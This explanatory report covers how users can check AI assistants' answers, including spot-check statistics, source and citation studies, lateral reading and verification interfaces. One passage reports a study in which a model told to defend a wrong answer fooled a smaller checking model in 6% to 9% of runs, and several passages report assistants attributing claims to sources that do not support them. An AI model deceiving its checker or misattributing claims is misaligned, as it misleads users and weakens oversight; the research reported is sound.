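She keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1, and multiplies it by 1 ÷ (1 − c/J) each time the claim passes a check. If the claim fails a check, she rejects it and stops. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the score has to reach 20.

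This rule works for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to beat a fair game. If the claim is false, the total grows with probability at most 1 − c/J and otherwise drops to zero, so it never rises on average. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching £20. This limit holds however many checks the organiser makes and however cleverly the assistant adapts its replies.

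### The itinerary as a test case

The traveller wants to know whether all 20 claims in the itinerary are true. If exactly one is false and she checks five different claims at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it, assuming for now that she can check each claim perfectly.

If she draws a claim at random each time and allows repeats, as in the conference example, the probability that she misses the false claim in n checks is 0.95ⁿ. She needs 59 checks to bring this below 5%, which takes nearly five hours at five minutes a check. Checking all 20 claims once takes an hour and 40 minutes and is certain to find the error.

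The checker's own mistakes are a bigger problem in long reviews. If she carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, she needs 60 checks instead of 59, and each one is a chance to mistake a true claim for a false one. If every slip has that effect, a fully correct itinerary passes all 60 checks only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). If she checks each of the 20 claims once, a correct itinerary passes about 67% of the time, and she catches a single false claim 98% of the time. In practice she would recheck a mismatch before rejecting the plan, which the formal rule doesn't allow for.

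Spot checks are much better at revealing an itinerary with several errors. If three of the 20 claims are false, checking five at random gives her a 60% chance of finding at least one. If she finds one, she should check the rest, since it shows only that the itinerary isn't fully correct.

The guarantee also requires that the list of claims be complete and that the user be able to check every claim on it. Only 12 of the traveller's 20 claims are easy to check. If the one false claim is equally likely to be any of the 20, checking those 12 misses it 40% of the time, and repeating the checks doesn't help. The list also doesn't include anything the assistant left out, such as a warning that the ferry doesn't sail in high winds.

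Choosing claims at random protects the traveller against an assistant that could predict what she will check. She has little reason to fear that, and good reason to begin with the claims that would harm her most if they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues offer a compromise, in which the user makes a random check with some fixed probability and otherwise follows her suspicions. If half of her checks are random, each pass counts for about half as much, and with the same 98% reliability she needs 121 passes.

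### When a few checks are enough

The method suits problems in which one small check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the answer. For example, a user can check the product of two large grids of numbers with a quick randomised test, which a wrong product fails at least half the time, instead of multiplying them again. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent tests.

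Zhang and colleagues assume certain rates of human error and calculate a risk of at most 3.3% for the five quick tests and 6.2% for one full multiplication by hand, although the full multiplication would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes. The comparison depends on those assumptions, because the risk of the full multiplication falls to 3.4% if they assume it is somewhat less taxing.

In an itinerary with 20 claims, a false opening time doesn't make the other 19 false, so checking one claim reveals little about the rest. A conference schedule has the same problem on a larger scale. If it has 100 requirements and the organiser judges each check correctly 90% of the time, more than 300 checks have to pass to keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%.

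Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second model questioned the first, without the formal rule for adding up evidence. On graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asking, the answers that Haiku accepted unrevised were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, it fooled Haiku in 6% to 9% of runs. The study tested no human users, so nobody knows how reliably people would carry out such checks or how soon they would tire.

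On a much harder exam, the questioning stopped working. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers without revision, but only 25% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. A newcomer who questions an assistant about medicine or law could easily do the same, challenging only the claims they partly understand.

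## Checking against web search and cited sources

An assistant's replies can contain only what the model learned or looked up, no matter how the traveller questions it. To check whether the museum opens on Mondays, she needs evidence from outside the conversation. The assistant may already have given her a link to such evidence, because assistants now search the web for many answers and cite pages they find.

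AI assistants vary widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat used search on 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, GPT-5.3-chat's answers that used search scored 3.50, compared with 2.81 for the same prompts with search switched off. Claude's scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). An answer with links may therefore be no more accurate than one without, but the links give the user a place to start checking.

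### From the claim to a second source

Suppose the itinerary includes the sentence "The city museum, free for students, opens at 10 on Mondays", followed by a link. The sentence contains several claims, and a page that supports one may not support the others. So the traveller first picks out the claim she needs, that the museum opens on the Monday of her visit.

Next she opens the cited page and finds the passage. The assistant has probably reworded its source, so she should search the page for a word that any statement about the hours would need, such as "Monday" or "closed". She should also read the surrounding lines, because the page may give Monday hours for July and August only, and the assistant may have left that out. Some interfaces display the passage beside the claim, so she doesn't have to search for it.

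Then she finds out who wrote the page and when. The museum's staff know their own hours, whereas a blogger may have visited once in 2019. Finally, she looks for a source that doesn't depend on the first, because two guidebooks that copied the hours from the same brochure would both repeat any mistake in it.

The author of a page about medicines or employment law is harder to judge, because a newcomer doesn't know which organisations in the field are reliable.

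### Lateral reading

Professional fact checkers have a way around this problem. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with PhDs, ten fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students think aloud while they judged websites. One task compared articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website has an official-looking logo, and its article has a medical author and a list of references.

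All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

Most of the historians and students read "vertically", staying on the site and studying its layout, tone and references. The fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average and opened new browser tabs to see what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. One fact checker spent eight seconds on the page before searching for the College's name. When he returned to the article a little over a minute later, he knew the group's history and recognised that its advice to schools not to single out any group of pupils was an argument against protecting gay pupils in particular. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

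The second task used a website about the minimum wage. A research institute claimed to run it, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. Every fact checker traced the site to the firm, taking just under three and a half minutes on average. Six of the ten historians did so in about six minutes, and 40% of the students did so in about seven.

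This method suits newcomers because the fact checkers didn't need to know anything about bullying or wages. They looked up who was behind the article and what others thought of them, which anyone can do without the expertise needed to judge whether the article was sound. In Goldman's terms, they relied on third parties and signs of a source's interests instead of the argument itself. A reader who can't assess an article's content also loses little by leaving it early.

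Lateral reading still takes some skill. One historian searched for the minimum-wage site's name without quotation marks and got a page of results from the group she was investigating. She added the word "conservative?", got another such page, and went back to reading the site. A fact checker investigating the institute skipped the first four search results and opened the fifth, which described it as a front group. Earlier in-person classes had successfully taught these habits to school and college students, according to *Lateral reading* (2021), a later study of an online college course.

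The results probably overstate how much the method helps on an ordinary page, because both tasks featured organisations that looked more neutral than they were. Lateral reading also checks the source rather than the claim, and a reputable tourist office may still list last year's ferry times. An assistant's answer has no author to investigate, so the traveller has to start from the pages it cites.

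### Whether searching exposes false answers

Before testing refusals, Nahar, Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on search, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025). They asked 560 American adults to each rate the accuracy of nine answers to general questions. Three answers were true, three contained a minor falsehood and three a major one. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, and the researchers checked by hand which were false.

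One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to search for themselves, starting from a query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of what they found. The groups' average ratings, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), were as follows.

| Answer | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
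|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

People became more sceptical of false answers whether they were shown search results or searched for themselves. The gap between their ratings of true answers and of answers with a minor falsehood roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when they were shown results and 0.74 when they searched. Only people who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. The two groups' search results were about equally relevant and correct, so the difference probably arose because people treat evidence differently when they have found it themselves. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust an AI system that supplies the evidence for its own answers.

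Even with search, people rated answers with a minor falsehood at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. The experiment also made checking easy, since participants in the third group had to search and, in both groups, about nine in ten sets of results included a right answer. When search results repeat the error, as they often did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more pages may not help. Nahar and colleagues also cite research by Aslett and others, published in *Nature* in 2024, which found that searching online to evaluate misinformation could make people more likely to believe it.

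A much smaller study seems to show search doing harm. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, had 15 young people with computing backgrounds judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results beside each answer. Of the 28 right answers, they accepted 70% at first and 77% with the results. Of the two wrong answers, they accepted an average of 1 at first and 1.47 with the results. They therefore accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers when they had the results, and they spent about twice as long on each (82 seconds instead of 39).

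The study is very weak evidence about detecting errors because it included only two wrong answers. One was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease, and the search results described tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease without explaining the difference. Other errors might have been easy to disprove. Huang and Hong also counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. By this count, participants rejected the wrong answers 15 times in the first round, but they seem to have called the answer incorrect in only three of those cases. Much of the apparent harm may therefore come from unsure participants who went on to accept a wrong answer. The paper's introduction gives 70% as the share of incorrect responses that participants identified, but in the results it is the share of right answers they accepted.

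Together, the two studies suggest that a search helps when the results clearly contain the right answer, but can mislead when they discuss the subject without answering the question. A newcomer would have trouble noticing that a page about tremor doesn't quite address her question.

### When the cited page doesn't exist

Instead of running her own search, the traveller can start from the assistant's citations, if there are any. *Sources of Truth* (2026) collected 1,140 answers to questions about mental health. Citations were missing from 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and 0.3% of answers from the search tool Perplexity.

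A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or supports the claim but is itself wrong.

Missing pages are the easiest to catch, because the link doesn't open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed to open, depending on the model. Some of those pages had presumably existed once, and the study classed a smaller share of links, 3.0% to 13.3%, as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which compiles long reports, had the highest rate on both measures. In a larger test with 168,021 links, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, of which about four (8.5%) didn't open.

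Amani and colleagues found a lower rate of invented links, 1% to 2%, both in tests of newer models and in conversations donated by 613 people. The rate may be lower because models have improved, or because everyday questions lead to better-known pages than research questions do.

A dead link, like an invented paper, doesn't show that the claim is false, but it can mislead people about the supposed publisher. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found assistants inventing links to its website, and worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on divisive topics.

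### When the page doesn't support the claim

Someone has to read a real page to find out whether it supports a claim. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries did this for 2,709 answers to news questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

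The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. These included missing sources, claims that nobody could trace, and citations that didn't support the text. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together. The journalists had told the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which may have encouraged false attributions. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave an explanation "according to CBC News" and listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

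ChatGPT answered a question about Chinese exports with many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources, and the Swiss journalist who checked the answer found the figures nearly impossible to verify. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico. It had used three, and the rest included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations", because the references give an impression of research without supporting the text.

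All four assistants have changed since then. The more recent study by Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used language models to check each claim against the pages the assistant had found. Fewer than half of the claims had support from the page cited directly after them. Other pages cited in the same answer supported many of the rest. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only from pages that the assistant had found but not cited, and at least 15% to 20% had no support from any page.

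So if the traveller opens a link and can't find the Monday hours, the claim may still be true, and she should check the answer's other links. If none of them contains the claim, she has good reason to doubt it. On the five-point scale, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 for accuracy when the citation beside them supported them and 2.84 when no page did. A language model assigned these scores, so they are rough, but unsupported claims scored lowest on every platform.

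### When the page is wrong

The most harmful failure occurs when a page supports a claim but is itself wrong, because the false claim then passes the check. This failure is also the hardest to measure, because researchers can't detect it by comparing the answer with its source. They have to establish separately whether the claim is true.

The broadcasters' study gives examples but no rate. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column without indicating that it was satire. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the country's army intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. Lateral reading would have exposed the Czech site quickly, but a reader who only compared the answer with the cited page would have found that they matched.

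In a search experiment by Nahar and colleagues, Google's top three results contained no right answer for about 9% of the fairly ordinary questions, which gives a rough idea of how often web searches fail.

### How seldom people open the links

Few readers open the sources that an AI answer cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025, they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to search pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

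People may see more summaries when they ask simple questions that need no further reading, which would produce the same pattern. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same figures, found that the differences remained after adjusting for features of the query. The 1% is probably slightly too low, because Pew recorded only the first three links in each summary. That figure also leaves out anyone who checked a summary by running another search.

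People report far more clicking than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in their search results said they always or often clicked the links. If those people clicked only half the time and everyone else never did, people would still click in about 17% of visits. The survey covered several countries and the tracking covered only one, but that can hardly explain such a large gap, so people probably overestimate how often they click.

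According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that only 4% of respondents always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% from search engines. Press Gazette's figure from the same report is 42%, but that is a share of the 10% or so of respondents who use chatbots for news, which makes it roughly 4% of all respondents. In Britain, Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. All of these figures are self-reported, and the Pew records are a good reason to suspect that they are too high.

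Even when asked to judge accuracy, people seem to open few of the cited sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, without mentioning the references to them. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references. The sample is tiny, and the click and hover counts may miss students who read a source's name without moving the mouse.

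### What links do to people who don't open them

Even if people rarely open citations, they may still treat the links as a sign that an answer is reliable. Wineburg and McGrew saw this happen with human-written pages. Seven of their ten historians mentioned the reference list under the College's article and treated it as a sign of legitimacy. One looked at the footnotes and concluded, "I can trust this site". Most of the ten references were to refereed journals, but four were to a free online dictionary, two blogs and a legal advocacy group.

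The results of the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta are less worrying, since sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But some participants opened the links, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a link from the effect of reading the page. An experiment that attached irrelevant links to some answers and prevented anyone from opening them would separate these effects better.

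A cited source's name may affect people's trust in an AI answer more than the presence of a link. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports on a survey that connects people's trust in AI answers with the news brands they cite. This calls for some caution, since news publishers would benefit if it were true. If it is true, false attributions are a serious problem. In the broadcasters' study, 54% of Gemini's answers attributed claims to a named outlet incorrectly or unverifiably, compared with no more than 4% for any other assistant.

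How often an AI assistant cites sources is almost useless for judging its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) told models to cite their sources and compared how often they did with how often they were right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but was right 93.7% of the time. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time.

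### When the web repeats the mistake

The last step of the check, finding an independent source, is supposed to catch pages that are wrong, but it fails if the second source got its information from the first. This was a problem long before AI assistants. Wineburg and McGrew describe a school history textbook which claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. No evidence supports this. The textbook's author had done her research online, and her sources included the website of an organisation devoted to honouring Confederate soldiers. A parent who doubted the website could have checked the textbook and found that it agreed.

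Machine-written pages make such circles easier to create. Suppose an assistant invents Monday hours for the museum, and a travel website publishes them unchecked, much as a tour company's website advertised hot springs in Tasmania that don't exist. When a traveller later asks about the museum's hours, the assistant finds the page through a search engine and cites it. She opens the link and sees that the page matches the answer. If she searches further, she may find other sites that used an assistant to write about the same museum, each in different words, so nothing shows that they share an origin.

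Agreement among web pages that copied an assistant's text proves much less than it seems to, as does agreement among assistants that share errors. A blog that copied the text adds no evidence that it is correct, however many others copied it too.

Even without copying, a search often leads back to the same few websites. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in both Google's AI summaries and its ordinary results, making up 15% of the links in the summaries and 17% in the results. Someone who checks a summary against the results below it may be reading the same pages twice. Different assistants can have quite different sources, though. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube led the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. These figures don't measure machine-written websites, and it is uncertain how often those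 undermine an ordinary check.

The best protection is a source whose author didn't need to look the fact up. The museum's staff decide when it opens, so their website or a phone call is far more reliable than any number of guides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is right about opening hours 85% of the time, and that the museum's page lists Monday hours 98% of the time when it opens on Mondays and 2% of the time when it doesn't. If the assistant says the museum opens on Mondays and the page lists Monday hours, the chance that it does open then is 99.6%. An official register, such as a government's list of licensed tour operators, is similarly reliable because the officials who keep it also grant the licences. A dated primary document, such as the ferry company's timetable for this season, lets her check whether it covers her visit. A document from before AI assistants existed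 can't have been copied from one, although it may well be out of date.

A venue's own website can also be unreliable, because the venue may neglect it or have an assistant write it. A fraudster can imitate an official page, so the traveller should reach the site through a route other than the assistant's link. The museum is the right source for its opening hours but not for whether it is worth visiting, because organisations are poor judges of themselves. When the German broadcaster DW asked Gemini what the chip maker Nvidia was famous for, half of its sources were Nvidia's own pages, and the answer read like a press release.

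For the seasickness tablet, the equivalent is the official leaflet for each medicine, which gives the date it was last revised. The traveller may still need the pharmacist's help to apply the leaflet's advice.

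## Interface designs meant to help people check

To check a cited page, the traveller has to open it, search for "Monday" and read the surrounding lines. An assistant's designers could save her that work by displaying the museum's sentence about its hours beside the claim. They could also colour the claims with the lowest model confidence, show her where the model gave different ferry times when it answered her question several times, or ask for her guess before revealing the answer.

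| Design | What the reader sees | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | The lines a claim came from, beside the answer or one click away | Finding the evidence and comparing it with the claim |
| Marked uncertainty | Coloured words, or a percentage for each claim | Becoming suspicious |
| Several answers | Alternative answers side by side, or marks where they differ | Becoming suspicious |
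| Enforced pauses | A question or task that she must finish before the answer appears or counts | Becoming suspicious, by giving doubt some time |

None of these designs judges a source for her or tells her when to stop looking, and newcomers find both hard.

### Explanations a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Improvement here means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

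Fok and Weld's main example is a maze in which an AI system says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone who doubts this has to solve the maze herself, unless the system also draws the path. She can then follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the drawing is wrong, but another path may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a path to one exit to be little help, because she would need paths to all three to compare them.

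Highlighting text in a source can help people verify some answers but not others. If an assistant says Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader can confirm it from one highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may condemn the film in the last line.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In five it did, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24 it didn't, and 21 of those showed no such gain. The remaining three did show one, but so did versions that gave people only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, which may have made the split look cleaner than it is,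 so newer experiments are a fairer test.

### The whole article, three paragraphs or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of support for checking an AI's work. The 162 participants, all members of the American public, read tables of details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each table had five entries, such as a study's location and main finding, and participants marked each one right or wrong. About 30% of the entries were wrong. The model's original answers had all been right, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones, such as saying that a Scottish study took place in Alberta, Canada.

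One group of 54 could open the full article. A second group of 54 saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched most closely to the entry's wording. A third group of 54 saw a language model's explanation of the entry. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
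| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong entries accepted (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right entries rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the rows above. Let a be the share of right entries that a group accepted and b the share of wrong ones. The group accepted 0.7a + 0.3b of all entries and judged 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b) correctly. The first expression minus the second is 0.6b − 0.3. For the explanation group this difference is 5.7 percentage points, so b is about 0.6.

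People with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong entries as people with the article, but they hardly ever rejected a right one, so the groups' overall accuracy differed by no more than chance could explain. If the same rates applied to the traveller's 17 true claims and three false ones, explanations would lead to the fewest mistakes overall, about two. Most of those would be false claims accepted, the kind of mistake that can send her to a closed museum. With the three paragraphs, she would accept only about 0.6 false claims on average but reject nearly three true ones.

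If a reader's time is worth £15 an hour, reading an explanation instead of the full article saves only about 8p per claim. If 5% of claims are wrong, the extra errors readers miss with the explanation cost more than that once a typical error costs about £5. This calculation ignores right answers rejected by mistake.

The study probably underestimates how much explanations can help people check. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each entry and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the entry. Even so, it sometimes explained why a false entry was wrong. An AI instructed to check the entries would presumably let fewer errors through. Participants rated the explanations as no more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article, but their trust in the AI that had filled in the table rose.

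The kind of support had no detectable effect on how accurately people judged short facts, such as a location. For entries that summarised or listed several points, people who saw the full article judged more accurately than people who saw explanations. People who saw only three paragraphs rejected more of these entries, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't cover everything in them. The traveller can therefore check the museum's hours against one quoted sentence, but she would want the whole page to check a claim about the main sights of the old town.

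On the whole, this supports Fok and Weld. An article or a paragraph can contradict a false entry, but an explanation written to defend the entry usually won't.

### Closer links between answer and source

If a passage helps people check an answer, highlighting the exact facts the answer uses should help more. *HoT* (2025), short for highlighted chain of thought, tested a display in which the model repeats the question and highlights the same key facts in the question and in its own answer. In the study, 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to school maths and reading questions, and half the answers were wrong. The screen showed everything needed to verify each answer, so by Fok and Weld's account the highlights should have been useful.

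Students checked answers faster with highlights, taking 47 seconds per answer compared with 62 without. They also recognised more of the right answers as right (84.5%, compared with 78.8%), but caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8%, compared with 72.2%). A highlight shows only that a number came from the question, but some students seem to have taken it as evidence that the model used the number correctly.

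Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If w is the share of wrong answers, highlights raise overall accuracy when

5.7 × (1 − w) > 17.4 × w,

which means when fewer than about a quarter of answers are wrong. Most assistants probably do better than that on everyday questions. For the traveller's itinerary, the highlights would save about one true claim from rejection and let through about half a false claim more. She gains only if accepting a false claim costs her less than about twice as much as rejecting a true one. These figures are rough. Students varied so much that the gain on right answers could easily be chance, though the loss on wrong ones is harder to dismiss.

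Fok and Weld's condition therefore looks necessary but not sufficient, because a display that makes an answer easy to verify can also make people feel they don't need to verify it.

A more demanding design, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 2026), broke both an assistant's answer and the scientific papers behind it into single claims. Clicking on a claim in the answer greyed out the rest of the text and brought up the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. Teal cards showed relevant claims that the answer had included, and red cards showed those it had left out, which a link to a source can't reveal. A bar across the top gave the proportion of each.

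Twenty-six NASA researchers improved a draft written by a model in two tasks, one with this interface and one with a simpler interface that highlighted source sentences. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2 with the simpler one), but they kept about as much of its text (75%, compared with 73%, by the study's measure). That measure counts changed words, so it doesn't show whether they fixed the errors. They also found the detailed interface less usable. It took about 90 seconds to answer a newly typed question, and slowness was one reason the study excluded 12 other participants.

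*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested, with eight people, software that looks for the smallest part of a document that supports an answer. Participants found long passages hard to interpret unless something inside them was highlighted. One trusted evidence more when it contained keywords from the question and the answer. Shared keywords are a poor guide even in short passages, because "The museum is no longer open on Mondays" contradicts the claim "The museum is open on Mondays" but shares almost every word with it.

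### Colouring the doubtful parts

Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that a model's internal confidence carries information that its written answers leave out. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested three ways of showing users this confidence in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They gave 192 Americans with degrees but no medical job eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the answer's links or search Google in a panel beside it.

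One group saw a single bar for the whole answer, with a longer red section indicating more uncertainty. A second group saw a diagram that linked the answer's central claim to statements for and against it, each with its own percentage. The percentages in both displays started from the model's own estimate. The third group saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model's uncertainty was higher, and could hide the lighter shading with a slider. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

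The shading comes from the probabilities with which the model chose its words. A word often consists of several pieces, so the software averages the logarithms of their probabilities, turns the average back into a probability and subtracts it from 1. A word made of two pieces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets

1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.4,

or 40% uncertainty. This measures hesitation over wording, which is only loosely related to truth. A model that could equally well write "shut" or "closed" will hesitate over a fact it has learned perfectly well, and one that has learned the wrong opening hours may not hesitate at all.

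None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Shading the uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps people thought an answer with little shading was mostly safe to trust.

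People who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers than the control group, but they did less to check them. The rate of link clicks fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and that of web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. (One of the reported ranges for link clicks goes above 100%, so these figures may be clicks per hundred questions.) One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information.

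The diagram may have helped people direct their remaining checks to the answers that needed them. People who saw it searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, while the control group showed no clear difference. The diagram still didn't help people get more questions right, possibly because the questions were so hard. One participant, who described checking carefully and feeling very confident, got half of them wrong.

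These results also fit Fok and Weld's thesis, since a percentage gives the reader nothing to verify. But they don't show that marking uncertainty can never work. The three displays used different methods to estimate it, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept overconfident estimates because current ones are often overconfident. Better estimates might help more.

Even good highlights could mislead readers about the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything without a highlight. Suppose the assistant marks five of the traveller's 20 claims, including two of the three false ones. The 15 unmarked claims then contain one error, so their error rate is about 7%, compared with 15% for all 20. That is low enough to justify skipping the restaurant's hours if looking them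 up takes five minutes, but not the visa rules, which are worth checking at any error rate above one in 600.

### Showing where answers disagree

An interface can also send the same question to the model several times and show the answers together, or mark the details that differ. The traveller then doesn't have to open new conversations and compare long plans by eye.

Like asking again by hand, this misses errors that the model repeats every time. *SpanUQ* describes them as a blind spot of uncertainty estimates based on consistency, so a display built on such estimates would leave them unmarked. A designer would also have to explain what the marks mean, because people don't always read disagreement as a warning. "These answers differ" would be an honest label for marked text, but labeling the rest "consistent" would be misleading because it could still contain repeated errors.

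### Making the reader stop and think

The remaining designs deliberately add work. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions when they make a person think about a decision before going on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test with AI advice in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the test found that forcing people to engage reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

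Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six such obstacles into a chatbot and had 24 people use them for short writing tasks. One made users draft their own reply before the model gave feedback and added ideas. Another blurred the reply except while the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, and a third revealed it for only 15 seconds at a time. The others required a prompt of at least 20 words, limited the model to one sentence, or had it answer only with questions. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six increased users' workload and the time they took, but also made them feel that the writing was more their own.

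Chen and Gero didn't test whether these designs helped people catch more errors, and some would probably make checking harder. A traveller with both hands on four keys can't open the museum's website in another tab. The timed version also disabled copying, so she couldn't paste a sentence into a search engine. People also look for ways around such rules. Users could easily pad a prompt to reach its minimum length, so the researchers added a filter for repetition.

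Asking readers to guess before they see the answer is more promising, because a guess that differs from the answer gives them a reason to look further. That reason is weak for newcomers, and their guesses may match a false answer. The traveller would probably guess that the museum opens on Mondays, and the assistant's false answer would seem to confirm the guess.

Ghosh and colleagues measured overreliance by having 214 participants review five AI-written drafts, each with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the drafts contained a planted error. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

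People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered what-ifs accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only reliable one, so the raw figures don't show that either exercise was better than none. Participants rated the combination as the most helpful, although it had no detectable advantage.

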